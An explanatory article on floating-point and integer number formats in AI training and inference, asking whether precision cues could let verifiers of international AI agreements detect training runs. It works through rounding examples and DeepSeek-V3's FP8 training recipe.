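# Numerical precision as a sign of AI training, and how FP8 and FP4 training weaken it

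## What is numerical precision, and why might it reveal training?

Numerical precision is how finely a number format can represent values. Each format stores a number in a fixed number of bits. How many bits it uses, and how it divides them, determines how large a value can be and how close together neighbouring values can be. A large language model consists mostly of billions of *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training sets the weights, and inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

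Developers have usually trained models in 16- and 32-bit formats, and have often converted the finished weights to 8 or 4 bits to run them more cheaply. Number formats might therefore help outside observers, such as a body checking an agreement that limits AI training, tell whether a computer is training a model or only running one. This clue has become less reliable, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model largely in 8 bits, researchers have trained other models in 4, and some finished models run in 16.

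### Floating-point formats

Training normally uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. A group of *E* bits holds the exponent, which places the number between two powers of two, and the remaining *M* bits hold the fraction (or mantissa), which picks a point between those powers. Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023), in *Unit Scaling*, a paper on low-precision training, give the standard formula:

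$$\text{value} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,e - \text{bias}} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^M}\right), \quad \text{bias} = 2^{E-1} - 1$$

Here *e* and *f* are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers. More exponent bits widen the format's range, and more fraction bits narrow the gaps between its values.

The number 0.1, for example, equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so it rounds 1.6 to the nearest eighth, 1.625, and stores 0.1 as 0.1015625. The 16-bit format BF16 has seven fraction bits and stores 0.1 as about 0.100098. In FP4, the 4-bit format, the smallest positive value is 0.5, so 0.1 rounds to zero.

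| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | about 0.000061 | about 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | about 0.000061 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | about 0.016 | 0.125 |
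| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The FP32, BF16 and FP16 rows follow from the bit counts and exponent limits that Blake and colleagues list. The FP8 limits come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), in which engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed the two 8-bit variants. The FP4 row follows *Float stored in 4 bits*, a page in the documentation of ONNX, an open standard for exchanging neural networks. "Normal" values are those that the formula above covers. Each format also has evenly spaced "subnormal" values closer to zero, down to about 0.002 in E4M3 and 0.5 in FP4.

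The two 16-bit formats make different trades between range and precision. BF16 has the range of FP32 but fewer digits than FP16. It stores 100,000 as 99,840, an error of 0.16%, while FP16 cannot store that number at all because its largest value is 65,504. Near 1, however, FP16 values are eight times closer together than BF16 values. The gaps between values also grow as the numbers get larger. In E4M3, values are 0.125 apart just above 1 and 32 apart just above 256.

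### Integers, scale factors and blocks

INT8 has no exponent. It holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127, evenly spaced, and software multiplies them by a *scale factor*, a higher-precision number shared by a whole array, to get the values they represent. If the largest magnitude in an array is 180 and the software maps it to 127, each integer step stands for about 1.42, and a value of 0.5 rounds to zero. Blake and colleagues calculated the effect on idealised data with rare large outliers. With the scale wide enough for the outliers, the lower 95% of the ordinary values landed on 3 of INT8's 256 levels, compared with 90 levels in an FP8 format with four exponent bits. Although the data were idealised, the calculation shows why even spacing suits some arrays badly. INT4 works the same way with 16 levels.

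Converting numbers to a format with fewer bits is called *quantization*. A finished model is convenient to quantize because its weights no longer change, so an engineer can choose the scale factors once, using some sample data to calibrate them.

FP4 needs scale factors even more than INT8 does. Its largest positive value, 6, is only 12 times its smallest, 0.5, according to *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025). The same ratio for E4M3 is about 229,000. One scale for a whole array cannot make up for FP4's narrow range, so engineers use *block scaling*, which gives each small group of numbers its own scale. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the MX formats, an open industry standard for block scaling in which 32 neighbouring values share one 8-bit scale that is always a power of two.

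Suppose the largest value in an FP4 block is 0.09. The usual conversion rule sets the scale to 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625. Dividing 0.09 by the scale gives 5.76, which rounds to 6 in FP4 and decodes to 0.09375. In the same block, 0.02 decodes to about 0.023, and 0.003 rounds to zero. If the block's largest value were much smaller, the scale would be smaller too, and 0.003 would not round to zero.

The scales take up little space. In the MXFP4 format, 32 values share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per value. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 values share an E4M3 scale, for an average of 4.5 bits, according to *MXCode* (2026). NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support both formats in hardware, according to *M2XFP* (2026).

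### What a training step and an inference step keep in memory

A neural network is a stack of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is matrix multiplication. The chip multiplies the numbers from the previous layer, called *activations*, by the current layer's weights and adds up the products. This addition is called *accumulation*, and chips normally do it in a wider format than the inputs use.

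A training step starts with a forward pass. The chip runs a batch of examples through all the layers and compares the model's predictions with the right answers to get the *loss*, a single number that measures the error. It stores the activations for the backward pass. In the backward pass, the chip works from the loss back to the first layer and computes *gradients*, which measure how much the loss would change if a weight or activation changed slightly. This is matrix multiplication again. At each layer, the chip multiplies the gradient from the layer above by the layer's weights to get the gradient for the layer below, and by the stored activations to get the gradient for the weights.

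The last step is the weight update, in which a rule called the *optimizer* moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most optimizers also use running averages of past gradients, called the *optimizer state*. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square.

Developers seldom run all of this in one format. In *mixed-precision training*, the chip does most of its arithmetic in a low-precision format and keeps selected quantities in a higher-precision one. Rouhani and colleagues describe a typical process. The chip converts both inputs of every matrix multiplication to the low-precision format, in both the forward and backward passes. The products are in an ordinary floating-point format, and operations such as normalisation run in BF16 or FP32. A separate FP32 copy of the weights, the *master weights*, is updated at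 every step, because rounding would erase small changes in a lower-precision copy.

Inference uses only the forward pass. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The chip holds one copy of the weights, the activations of the layer it is working on, and a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it does not have to recompute them. It can discard the rest of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, and it stores no gradients or optimizer state.

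For inference in INT8, the weights of a 7-billion-weight model take up 7 gigabytes. Conventional mixed-precision training with Adam stores a BF16 working copy (14 gigabytes), FP32 master weights (28) and two FP32 averages (56). The total is 98 gigabytes before any gradients or activations, fourteen times as much as for inference. Number formats explain only part of this difference. Training stores four numbers per weight instead of one, and they average 3.5 bytes each instead of one byte. Even if training used 8 bits throughout, these numbers would take up four times as much memory as the INT8 weights.

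### The verification problem

Governments that agree to limit AI development will want to know whether the others are complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, since a state that holds back alone could fall behind.

An international agreement on AI might cap the computing power used to train a single model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes this among its example goals, in which a verifier (the party that checks) knows where the data centres are and wants assurance that nobody is using them for a large training run. Inference, or running a model that has already been trained, may remain legal. Hospitals, companies and ministries would then keep using existing models on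 the same kinds of chip that could train new ones. Counting chips is therefore not enough, and the verifier has to find out what the operator (the party that runs the chips) is doing with them.

The simplest way to detect training would be to read the operator's code, but the operator would have good reasons to refuse. Baker and colleagues say any workable scheme must protect models, data and code from theft. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that commercial cloud companies also typically cannot inspect their customers' code or data, though they do hold records of hardware use, power consumption and network traffic. Heim and colleagues think these records are probably enough to recognise large training runs. But they warn that laboratory results may not carry over to real data centres, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high when each false alarm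 might reach a regulator.

*Workload classification* means judging from outside what kind of computation a chip is running. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attempt this with a probe on a chip's power cable. They start from the fact that the backward pass and the weight update never occur in inference, and they found the update to be the easiest part of training to recognise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) follows them in counting a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete update.

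That definition of training covers much more than an agreement is likely to restrict. A company that fine-tunes an existing model on its own documents also runs backward passes and updates weights. Any sign of training, including numerical precision, would appear in both this small job and a forbidden large one, so the verifier would still have to establish the scale from other records, such as the number of chips and the hours they ran.

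### The expected contrast

A *precision cue* is any observable fact about number formats that makes training more or less likely. The conventional picture offers several of them.

| Quantity | Conventional training | Conventional inference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | FP16 or BF16 working copy, plus FP32 master weights that change at every step | One fixed copy in INT8, INT4 or FP4 |
| Gradients | FP16 or BF16; with FP16, usually loss scaling | None |
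| Optimizer state | FP32 | None |
| Accumulation | FP32 | 32-bit integers, where weights and activations are both INT8 |

*Loss scaling*, in the second row, means multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass so that small gradients do not round to zero. The optimizer later divides the gradients by the same constant. Blake and colleagues called loss scaling "often essential" for accurate training in FP16 and FP8. They also gave the strongest version of the contrast between training and inference, presenting it as the settled view in 2023 that integer formats are enough for inference but training requires floating point. Each row of the table is a separate claim about practice, and the following sections test these claims.

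The claim about inference had mixed support even then. Rouhani and colleagues converted the weights and activations of GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight language model, directly from FP32 to block-scaled INT8, and its scores stayed within the statistical noise of the original on every task they tried. With FP4 for both, accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 0.755 to 0.623. Micikevicius and colleagues got worse results with INT8. On a 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.51 to 10.29, while E4M3 gave 8.41. Much of the difference between the two INT8 results is probably because Micikevicius and colleagues used one scale factor for each whole array of activations, while Rouhani and colleagues used one for every 32 values. An operator using INT8 with one scale factor per array therefore had a reason to stay with floating point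 for inference too.

Some rows of the table are also less useful as evidence about precision than they seem. Inference has no gradients or optimizer state in any format, so a verifier who could see them would already know that the chip was training. Precision helps only a verifier who sees less, such as one who can tell that a chip is doing a lot of 16-bit arithmetic but not what the arithmetic is for. FP32 accumulation looks like a doubtful sign of training. Micikevicius and colleagues describe 32-bit output as the ordinary behaviour of matrix-multiplication instructions on 16-bit inputs, so a model running inference in BF16 produces it too.

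A cue's strength as evidence depends on how much more often it appears in training than in inference. Suppose, with invented figures, that heavy 16-bit arithmetic appears in 95% of training jobs and 5% of inference jobs. Observing it would then multiply the odds that a job is training by 19. If it appeared in 50% of inference jobs instead, observing it would multiply the odds by only 1.9, which would be of little use to an inspector.

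The opposite inference, that a low-precision workload is not training, matters more when an operator is trying to cheat, and Heim and colleagues mention non-standard number formats as one possible way to disguise training. An honest operator's training might come to look the same simply because the operator uses the formats that the hardware supports. Micikevicius and colleagues said an advantage of FP8 training is that "inference and training use the same datatypes", which spares developers a conversion step. They recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, so the choice of 8-bit format could still help distinguish training from inference, though they added that some networks train with only one of the two.

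## Why did training need more bits than inference?

Training changes every weight many times by tiny amounts, while inference only reads the weights. NVIDIA engineers trained the 12-billion-weight model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of about 6 million, so each weight was updated roughly 1.7 million times. Rounding a finished weight once shifts it only slightly, but rounding it after every update can cancel the updates.

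Developers used to avoid this problem by training entirely in FP32. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), from Baidu and NVIDIA, showed how to move most of the work to FP16. GPUs of the time did FP16 arithmetic two to eight times faster than FP32, and FP16 roughly halved the total memory that training needed. To match the accuracy of FP32, the method added master weights, loss scaling and FP32 accumulation, each of which addresses a different kind of rounding error.

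### Small updates vanish

Suppose a weight is 0.02 and the optimizer computes an update of 0.000001. The chip adds the two and rounds the sum to the nearest value the format can hold. If the update is less than half the gap between neighbouring values, the sum rounds back to the old weight. An equally small update at the next step is lost in the same way.

| Format | Gap between values near 0.02 | Stored value of 0.02 | Stored value after 10,000 updates of 0.000001 |
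|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | about 0.000000002 | 0.02 | about 0.03 |
| FP16 | about 0.000015 | 0.020004 | 0.020004 |
| BF16 | about 0.00012 | 0.020020 | 0.020020 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | about 0.002 | 0.019531 | 0.019531 |

The updates should have raised the weight by half. In FP32 they do, and in the other three formats the weight never moves.

An update of this size is realistic. Adam's updates are usually no larger than roughly the *learning rate*, which the developer sets to control how far the weights move at each step. For the 12-billion-weight model, NVIDIA's engineers kept the learning rate at 0.00045 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.0000045 over the last fifth. Updates are therefore more likely to vanish late in training, when adjustments are smallest.

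Whether rounding erases an update depends on the size of the weight relative to the update. Narang and colleagues put the threshold for FP16 at a ratio of 2,048, which is 2 to the power of the number of fraction bits plus one. The same rule gives 256 for BF16, 16 for E4M3 and about 17 million for FP32. The exact threshold varies by up to a factor of two, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two. The ratio in the example is 20,000.

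FP16 can also round an update to zero before it is added to the weight. The smallest positive value in FP16 is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. In a speech-recognition model that Narang and colleagues trained, about 5% of the weight gradients were smaller than that, and multiplying them by the learning rate made them smaller still.

### Master weights

Mixed-precision training keeps an FP32 copy of the weights, called the master weights, so that small updates can add up instead of being lost to rounding. Before each forward pass, the chip rounds this copy to FP16 or BF16 and uses the rounded version for the matrix multiplications.

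In the example, the FP32 copy grows by 0.000001 at each step. The BF16 working copy stays at 0.020020 for the first 80 steps, then jumps to 0.020142 at the 81st and again about every 122 steps. The model computes with a slightly outdated weight, but the FP32 copy keeps every update.

Narang and colleagues tested this by training a Mandarin speech-recognition model on about 800 hours of recordings, with 20 passes through the data, in FP32, in FP16 with an FP32 master copy, and in FP16 without one. The version with the master copy matched FP32, while the version without it had an 80% relative loss of accuracy. The master copy increased the memory needed for weights by 50% compared with FP32 training, but stored activations took up most of the memory in these networks, and FP16 halved the memory they needed.

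The paper also said that not every network needs master weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to current practice, says that short fine-tuning runs with a large learning rate often work in BF16 alone, while reinforcement learning and long runs with small updates need the FP32 master copy. This would suit a verifier fairly well, since an agreement is more likely to restrict long runs, but researchers have also looked for ways to drop the master copy in those runs.

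### Stochastic rounding

Another remedy keeps the low-precision format and changes the rounding rule. *Stochastic rounding* rounds a number up or down at random, and the closer the number is to one of its neighbours, the more likely it is to go there. If ε is the gap between neighbouring values and ⌊x⌋ is the largest representable value not above x, then:

$$\text{Round}(x) = \begin{cases} \lfloor x \rfloor & \text{with probability } 1 - \dfrac{x - \lfloor x \rfloor}{\varepsilon} \\ \lfloor x \rfloor + \varepsilon & \text{with probability } \dfrac{x - \lfloor x \rfloor}{\varepsilon} \end{cases}$$

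The average result of stochastic rounding is exactly x. In BF16, the update of 0.000001 covers 0.8% of the gap to the next value, so the weight jumps to that value about once in 122 steps. After 10,000 updates it has made about 82 jumps and is typically within about 0.001 of 0.03. In E4M3 it makes only about five jumps, and the typical error is four times as large. Stochastic rounding replaces the bias with noise, which grows as the format gets coarser.

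Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues tested the method at IBM in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015), which cites a 1992 paper that had already rounded weight updates at random. They stored everything, including the weights and the updates, in 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced like integers, and kept no high-precision master copy. They then varied how many of the 16 bits came after the binary point. More of these fractional bits mean smaller gaps between numbers but a narrower range. The tasks were to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and to sort small colour photographs into ten classes (CIFAR10).

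| Network and data | Test error, 32-bit floating point | 16-bit, round to nearest | 16-bit, stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.4% | No visible loss with 14 fractional bits, worse with fewer | No significant loss down to 8 fractional bits |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.77% | Did not converge | 0.83% with 14 fractional bits, 0.90% with 12 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR10 | 24.6% | Began to collapse after a few passes through the data | 25.4% with 14 fractional bits, 28.8% with 12 |

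When ordinary rounding failed on the first network, most of the updates were rounding to zero. A run on CIFAR10 supports this explanation. After 100 passes with 12 fractional bits, training had stalled at 28.8% error. Adding four more fractional bits brought the error close to the 32-bit result within 15 to 20 further passes. The early low-precision training had done no lasting harm, and the network had only needed finer steps to finish.

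These were small networks, so the result alone is weak evidence about language models, but it did show that 32-bit storage was one solution among several. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) later matched 32-bit accuracy on many models using only 16-bit arithmetic. It combined stochastic rounding with Kahan summation, which stores the rounding error from each addition and adds it back later.

For years, hardware was the obstacle to stochastic rounding. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), NVIDIA's GPUs at the time didn't have it built in, and doing it in software used up the time that low precision saved. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can do it in hardware when they convert numbers to FP4. The engineers who trained the 12-billion-weight model found it essential for gradients. They advise against it in the forward pass, because it produces a larger rounding error than rounding to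 nearest.

Inference has only a forward pass, so an operator running a finished model has little reason to use stochastic rounding. If a verifier could see a chip using it heavily, that would suggest the chip was training a model. Low-precision training has made this sign more common.

### Small gradients underflow

Gradients can also be so small that the format stores them as zero before they reach the optimizer, which is called *underflow*. In FP16, a gradient of 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸) underflows because it is less than half the smallest positive value the format can store.

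Loss scaling prevents this. By the chain rule, multiplying the loss by 1,024 multiplies every gradient in the backward pass by 1,024. The gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.00001024, which FP16 can store with an error of about 0.1%. The gradient is later divided by 1,024 in FP32, which can represent numbers that small.

The factor cannot be arbitrarily large, because the largest value FP16 can hold is 65,504. With a factor of 1,024, any gradient above 64 overflows to infinity, and an update with an infinite gradient would ruin the weights. Software therefore usually adjusts the factor during the run. The recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* starts at a value such as 32,768. If a gradient overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the factor. After enough steps without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

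Narang and colleagues found that some networks needed loss scaling and others did not. Six image classifiers, including the widely used ResNet-50, matched their FP32 accuracy when trained in FP16 without it. The object detector Multibox SSD failed to train without it, but with a scaling factor of 8 it reached a precision of 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. A language model trained on a billion words diverged after 300,000 steps without loss scaling, and a factor of 128 fixed this. So even in 2017, a chip could be training a network without using loss scaling.

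BF16 then made loss scaling largely unnecessary. It has the range of FP32, so it can easily hold a gradient of 10⁻⁸. In *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues at Intel and Facebook tested the format by rounding FP32 numbers to BF16 precision before each matrix multiplication. They trained networks for image recognition, speech, translation, image generation and advertising recommendations, without loss scaling or changes to any other settings. A German-to-English translation model scored 29.3 in both formats on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and the image classifier AlexNet reached 57.2% accuracy in BF16 and 57.4% in FP32.

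Training in BF16 still needed master weights, because BF16 loses updates more easily than FP16 does. Kalamkar and colleagues kept an FP32 copy for the weight update. The FP32 master copy therefore remained a sign of ordinary training for longer than loss scaling did.

BF16 had largely removed the need for loss scaling before FP8 training was practical. NVIDIA's A100 chip already ran BF16 matrix multiplication as fast as FP16, according to the specifications NVIDIA (2022) published with its successor, the H100, the company's first data-centre chip with FP8. A verifier who looked for loss scaling would have missed BF16 training runs on the A100. Loss scaling has not disappeared entirely, though. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16, and with it loss scaling, for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and notes that the main training frameworks let a developer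 turn it on with a single setting.

### Long sums lose digits

A layer of the 12-billion-weight model that takes in 5,120 activations adds up 5,120 products for every number it produces. If the chip kept the running total in a low-precision format, the total would soon be so large that the next product would be less than half the gap between neighboring values in that format and would be rounded away, as a small update is.

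Adding 1 to a running total 5,120 times shows how fast this happens. FP32 gives the correct total. FP16 stops at 2,048, because the next value it can hold is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds back down. BF16 stops at 256 and E4M3 at 16. Real products vary in size and sign, so their totals seldom get stuck this completely, but they lose digits in the same way.

With a wider accumulator, the chip rounds only the final total. Narang and colleagues found that some of their FP16 models were less accurate than FP32 models unless they accumulated in FP32. On their fixed-point chip, Gupta and colleagues added up products of numbers no wider than 18 bits in a 48-bit register.

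Hardware documentation shows that FP32 accumulation is an unreliable sign of training, because matrix instructions ordinarily produce 32-bit output. Intel's server processors have an instruction for multiplying BF16 matrices, *TDPBF16PS*, that always accumulates in FP32, whether or not a backward pass follows. The corresponding INT8 instructions (*TDPBSSD/TDPBSUD/TDPBUSD/TDPBUUD*) accumulate in 32-bit integers. NVIDIA describes the H100's FP8 units as hardware for both training and inference, with a choice of FP16 or FP32 accumulation.

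Inference also uses wide accumulators. According to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), most common accelerators add up products in a wider accumulator, then may convert the total back to a narrower format before storing it. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports that Intel's Gaudi accelerators always accumulate FP8 products in FP32. FP32 accumulation was therefore never a sign of training. At most it shows that the inputs were floating-point numbers rather than integers, which a verifier able to see the accumulator could probably tell anyway.

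On some chips the cue can even be reversed. The same cost comparison reports that NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, keep only 14 bits when accumulating FP8 products, whatever the format of the final result. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same limit on the H800, another Hopper chip, and says DeepSeek worked around it by moving partial sums to FP32. It also notes that some FP8 training software left the limit in place. A chip training in FP8 with that software would add up its products less precisely than a chip running a finished model in BF16.

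### Finished weights need rounding only once

Rounding does much less harm once training has ended. FP32 training moved the example weight from 0.02 to 0.03, and rounding the finished value to E4M3 gives about 0.0293, an error of 2.3%. Training in E4M3 without master weights or stochastic rounding would have left the weight at 0.0195, losing the whole improvement.

Rounding errors are also easier to manage in inference than in training. In a finished model, some weights round up and others down, so their errors partly cancel within each sum of thousands of products. The same rounded weights serve every user, so the developer can measure the damage before release and use finer scale factors or more bits if it is too great. In training, an update that is rounded away is harder to notice, because the weight doesn't change and the loss just stops improving or improves more slowly than it should.

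This is why researchers could lower the precision of inference long before that of training. Gupta and colleagues observed in 2015 that most earlier studies of low precision covered only inference and assumed a network already trained in high precision. *DHFP-PE* (2026), which presents a circuit design for inference, still describes using higher precision for training than for inference as current practice.

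Training needs a precise place to add up updates, enough range for gradients, and a wide accumulator for sums, but it doesn't need precise inputs to the matrix multiplications, which are nearly all of the work. In an ordinary layer, the chip does about three multiplications per weight for each token, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With 6 million tokens in a batch, that makes about 18 million low-precision multiplications per weight for every update, while the update itself takes at most a few dozen FP32 operations. A chip could therefore train a model while doing almost all of its arithmetic in 8 bits.

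## How did FP8 training work at full scale in DeepSeek-V3?

DeepSeek used FP8 training at full scale for DeepSeek-V3 and published its method in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 chips. It is a *mixture of experts*, so most of its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating module chooses which of them process each token. Each of these layers sends a token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that processes every token, so a token uses only about 37 billion of the weights. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on hardware by DeepSeek's engineers, estimates that training took about 250 billion operations per token, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for all 14.8 trillion tokens.

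### The road to FP8

Micikevicius and colleagues proposed the formats in 2022, two years before DeepSeek-V3. They widened the range of E4M3 by reusing most of the bit patterns that floating-point standards reserve for infinity and invalid results, which raised its largest value from 240 to 448. The values in a large model still span a much wider range than E4M3 can represent, and FP8 also has very coarse steps. *FP8-LM* (2023), an early study of training language models in FP8, lists these as the two main obstacles. Early recipes dealt with the limited range by giving each array its own scale factor and by storing gradients in E5M2.

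Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) was the first report of a very large FP8 training run. It announced a model for the company's assistant Pi, trained on 5,000 H100 chips "in fp8 mixed precision" with about 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The announcement is good evidence that an FP8 run of this size was possible in 2023, but it doesn't describe which parts of training ran in FP8, so other developers could not copy the method. It also doesn't compare the model with a BF16 version.

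Few developers seem to have tried FP8 training at full scale before DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA's training software had supported FP8 for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, nobody had used it to train a large open-source model. *To FP8 and Back Again* argues that the earlier recipes were not stable enough to train language models cheaply, since otherwise DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own low-level code. None of the earlier schemes it lists gave a separate scale factor to anything smaller than a row of an array. Inflection-2 is evidence against the broadest version of this argument, because Inflection had completed a larger run a year earlier, but nobody outside the company could tell how much extra engineering that run took.

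### Three multiplications in FP8

DeepSeek ran all three matrix multiplications in an ordinary layer, one forward and two backward, in FP8, with outputs in BF16 or FP32. In theory, this is twice as fast as using BF16. It also saves memory, because the chip can use FP8 to store activations for the backward pass.

DeepSeek used E4M3 for everything, including gradients. According to *To FP8 and Back Again*, no known earlier work had used E4M3 in the backward pass. A verifier who looked for E5M2 as a sign of training would therefore have missed DeepSeek-V3.

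Later work suggests that developers will not go back to E5M2. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, compared E4M3 and E5M2 for gradients, with block scaling. A model with 843 million weights trained about equally well with either format, but a model with 8 billion weights did substantially worse with E5M2. Once each block has its own scale, the extra range of E5M2 is of little use, and larger models need the extra bit of precision in E4M3.

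### Scale factors for small groups

As with INT8, one scale factor per array works badly when a few values are much larger than the rest. Suppose the largest activation in an array is 1,000. To fit it within E4M3's maximum of 448, the software has to divide every value by about 2.23, and an activation of 0.002 then rounds to zero. If the software instead scales each group of 128 activations separately, then in a group whose largest value is 0.5, it stores 0.002 as about 0.00195, an error of 2.3%.

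DeepSeek grouped activations and weights differently for scaling. Activations form a table with one row for each token and one column for each channel, or position in the layer's input. The software splits each row into 1×128 tiles, each with its own scale factor for 128 neighbouring channels of one token. DeepSeek-V3 has about 7,000 channels, so each token gets more than 50 scale factors per layer. For weights, each scale factor covers a block of 128 input channels by 128 output channels. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8* describes FP32 as the typical format for scale factors in such schemes. FP32 scale factors would add about 3% to the size of the activations and about 0.02% to the size of the weights.

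The tiles are awkward in the backward pass, which needs the activations regrouped into tiles of 128×1. Square blocks would only need transposing, so DeepSeek's engineers tried 128×128 blocks for the multiplication that passes gradients down to the layer below. In a test on a model with 16 billion weights over about 300 billion tokens, training diverged, meaning that the loss grew out of control. The engineers suspect that gradients differ too much from token to token. A few tokens with very large gradients would set the scale for the whole block, and the smaller gradients of other tokens would be lost.

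DeepSeek also measured the largest value in each group each time it converted numbers to FP8. Earlier software often used *delayed scaling*, which sets the scale from the largest values in recent steps. According to NVIDIA, a brief spike can contaminate that history and make training diverge.

### Partial sums in FP32

The H800's limited accumulation precision was a separate problem, because better scale factors don't stop a sum from losing digits as it grows. Zhao and colleagues explain that the chip's matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, handle FP8 products 32 at a time. The units align the products with the largest one and keep only the top 13 fraction bits. The sum then goes into a 22-bit register with 8 exponent bits and 13 fraction bits. When the running total is around 100, neighbouring values in that register are about 0.008 apart, roughly a thousand times the spacing in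 FP32.

DeepSeek measured the effect by multiplying random matrices in which each result was a sum of 4,096 products. The largest error was nearly 2%. That is a large error to add to every layer of a model, and it grows in wider models because their sums are longer.

To limit the loss of precision, DeepSeek had the Tensor Cores add up only 128 products at a time, so a sum of 4,096 products becomes 32 partial sums. The software copies each partial sum to an FP32 register in the chip's general-purpose units, multiplies it by the scale factors and adds it to an FP32 total. Tiles are also 128 values wide, so the same step can apply each tile's scale. The H800 can run two groups of threads at once, so one group keeps the Tensor Cores busy while the other moves its partial sums. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without adding much overhead.

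DeepSeek's two accounts differ on how much overhead this added. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the extra work of applying the scale factors as minimal. A few months later, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the frequent data movement reduced efficiency, and they asked chipmakers to build wider accumulators and to apply scale factors inside the matrix units. The online technical notes *low precision training* cite an NVIDIA estimate that DeepSeek's method was only 38% faster than BF16. If the estimate is right, the workaround and the operations that stayed in higher precision cancelled more than half of the theoretical gain.

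### What stayed in 16 and 32 bits

DeepSeek moved most of the multiplication to FP8 and left the weight update close to the conventional arrangement.

| Quantity | Conventional mixed precision | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the multiplications | BF16 | FP8 (E4M3) |
| Activations entering linear layers | BF16 | FP8 (E4M3) |
| Gradients of activations | BF16 | FP8 (E4M3) |
| Gradients of weights, added up over a batch | BF16 | FP32 |
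| Adam's two running averages | FP32 | BF16 |
| Master weights | FP32 | FP32 |
| Accumulation | FP32 | About 14 bits for 128 products, then FP32 |

DeepSeek also kept the embedding (which turns tokens into the first activations), the output head (which turns the last activations into predictions), the gating modules, normalisation and the attention operations in BF16 or FP32. It did so because some operations are sensitive to rounding and others use so little compute that FP8 would save almost nothing.

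DeepSeek spread the optimizer's master weights over many GPUs so that no single chip had to store them all. The software finds the largest value in each 128×128 block of weights, then converts the weights to FP8 for the multiplications. Weights change only once per step, so a training program can convert them for the first small batch and reuse the result for the rest of the step. NVIDIA's Megatron-Core, a widely used training program, has a setting that does this. The next update makes the FP8 copy out of date, which never happens in inference.

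The master weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 2.7 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Adam's averages take up another 2.7 terabytes in BF16. They would have taken 5.4 terabytes in FP32, so using BF16 cut the total from 8.1 terabytes to 5.4, which is still eight times the size of the FP8 weights.

FP8 saves only a small share of the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that training the model in BF16 on 256 GPUs, without other memory-saving techniques, would take 199.5 gigabytes per GPU, including 131 for activations. Only about 32 gigabytes of those activations are inputs to linear layers, which FP8 can halve. FP8 therefore saves about 16 gigabytes per GPU, or 8% of the total, so a verifier who judged training by its memory use would notice little change.

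DeepSeek stored some activations in its own 12-bit format, E5M6, because neither FP8 nor BF16 suited them. These activations serve both a linear layer and the attention operation before it, and attention needs more digits than FP8 has. The experts are spread over many GPUs, and sending each token's activations to them in FP8 instead of BF16 halved that network traffic. The experts' outputs came back in BF16 because DeepSeek judged that step too sensitive for 8 bits.

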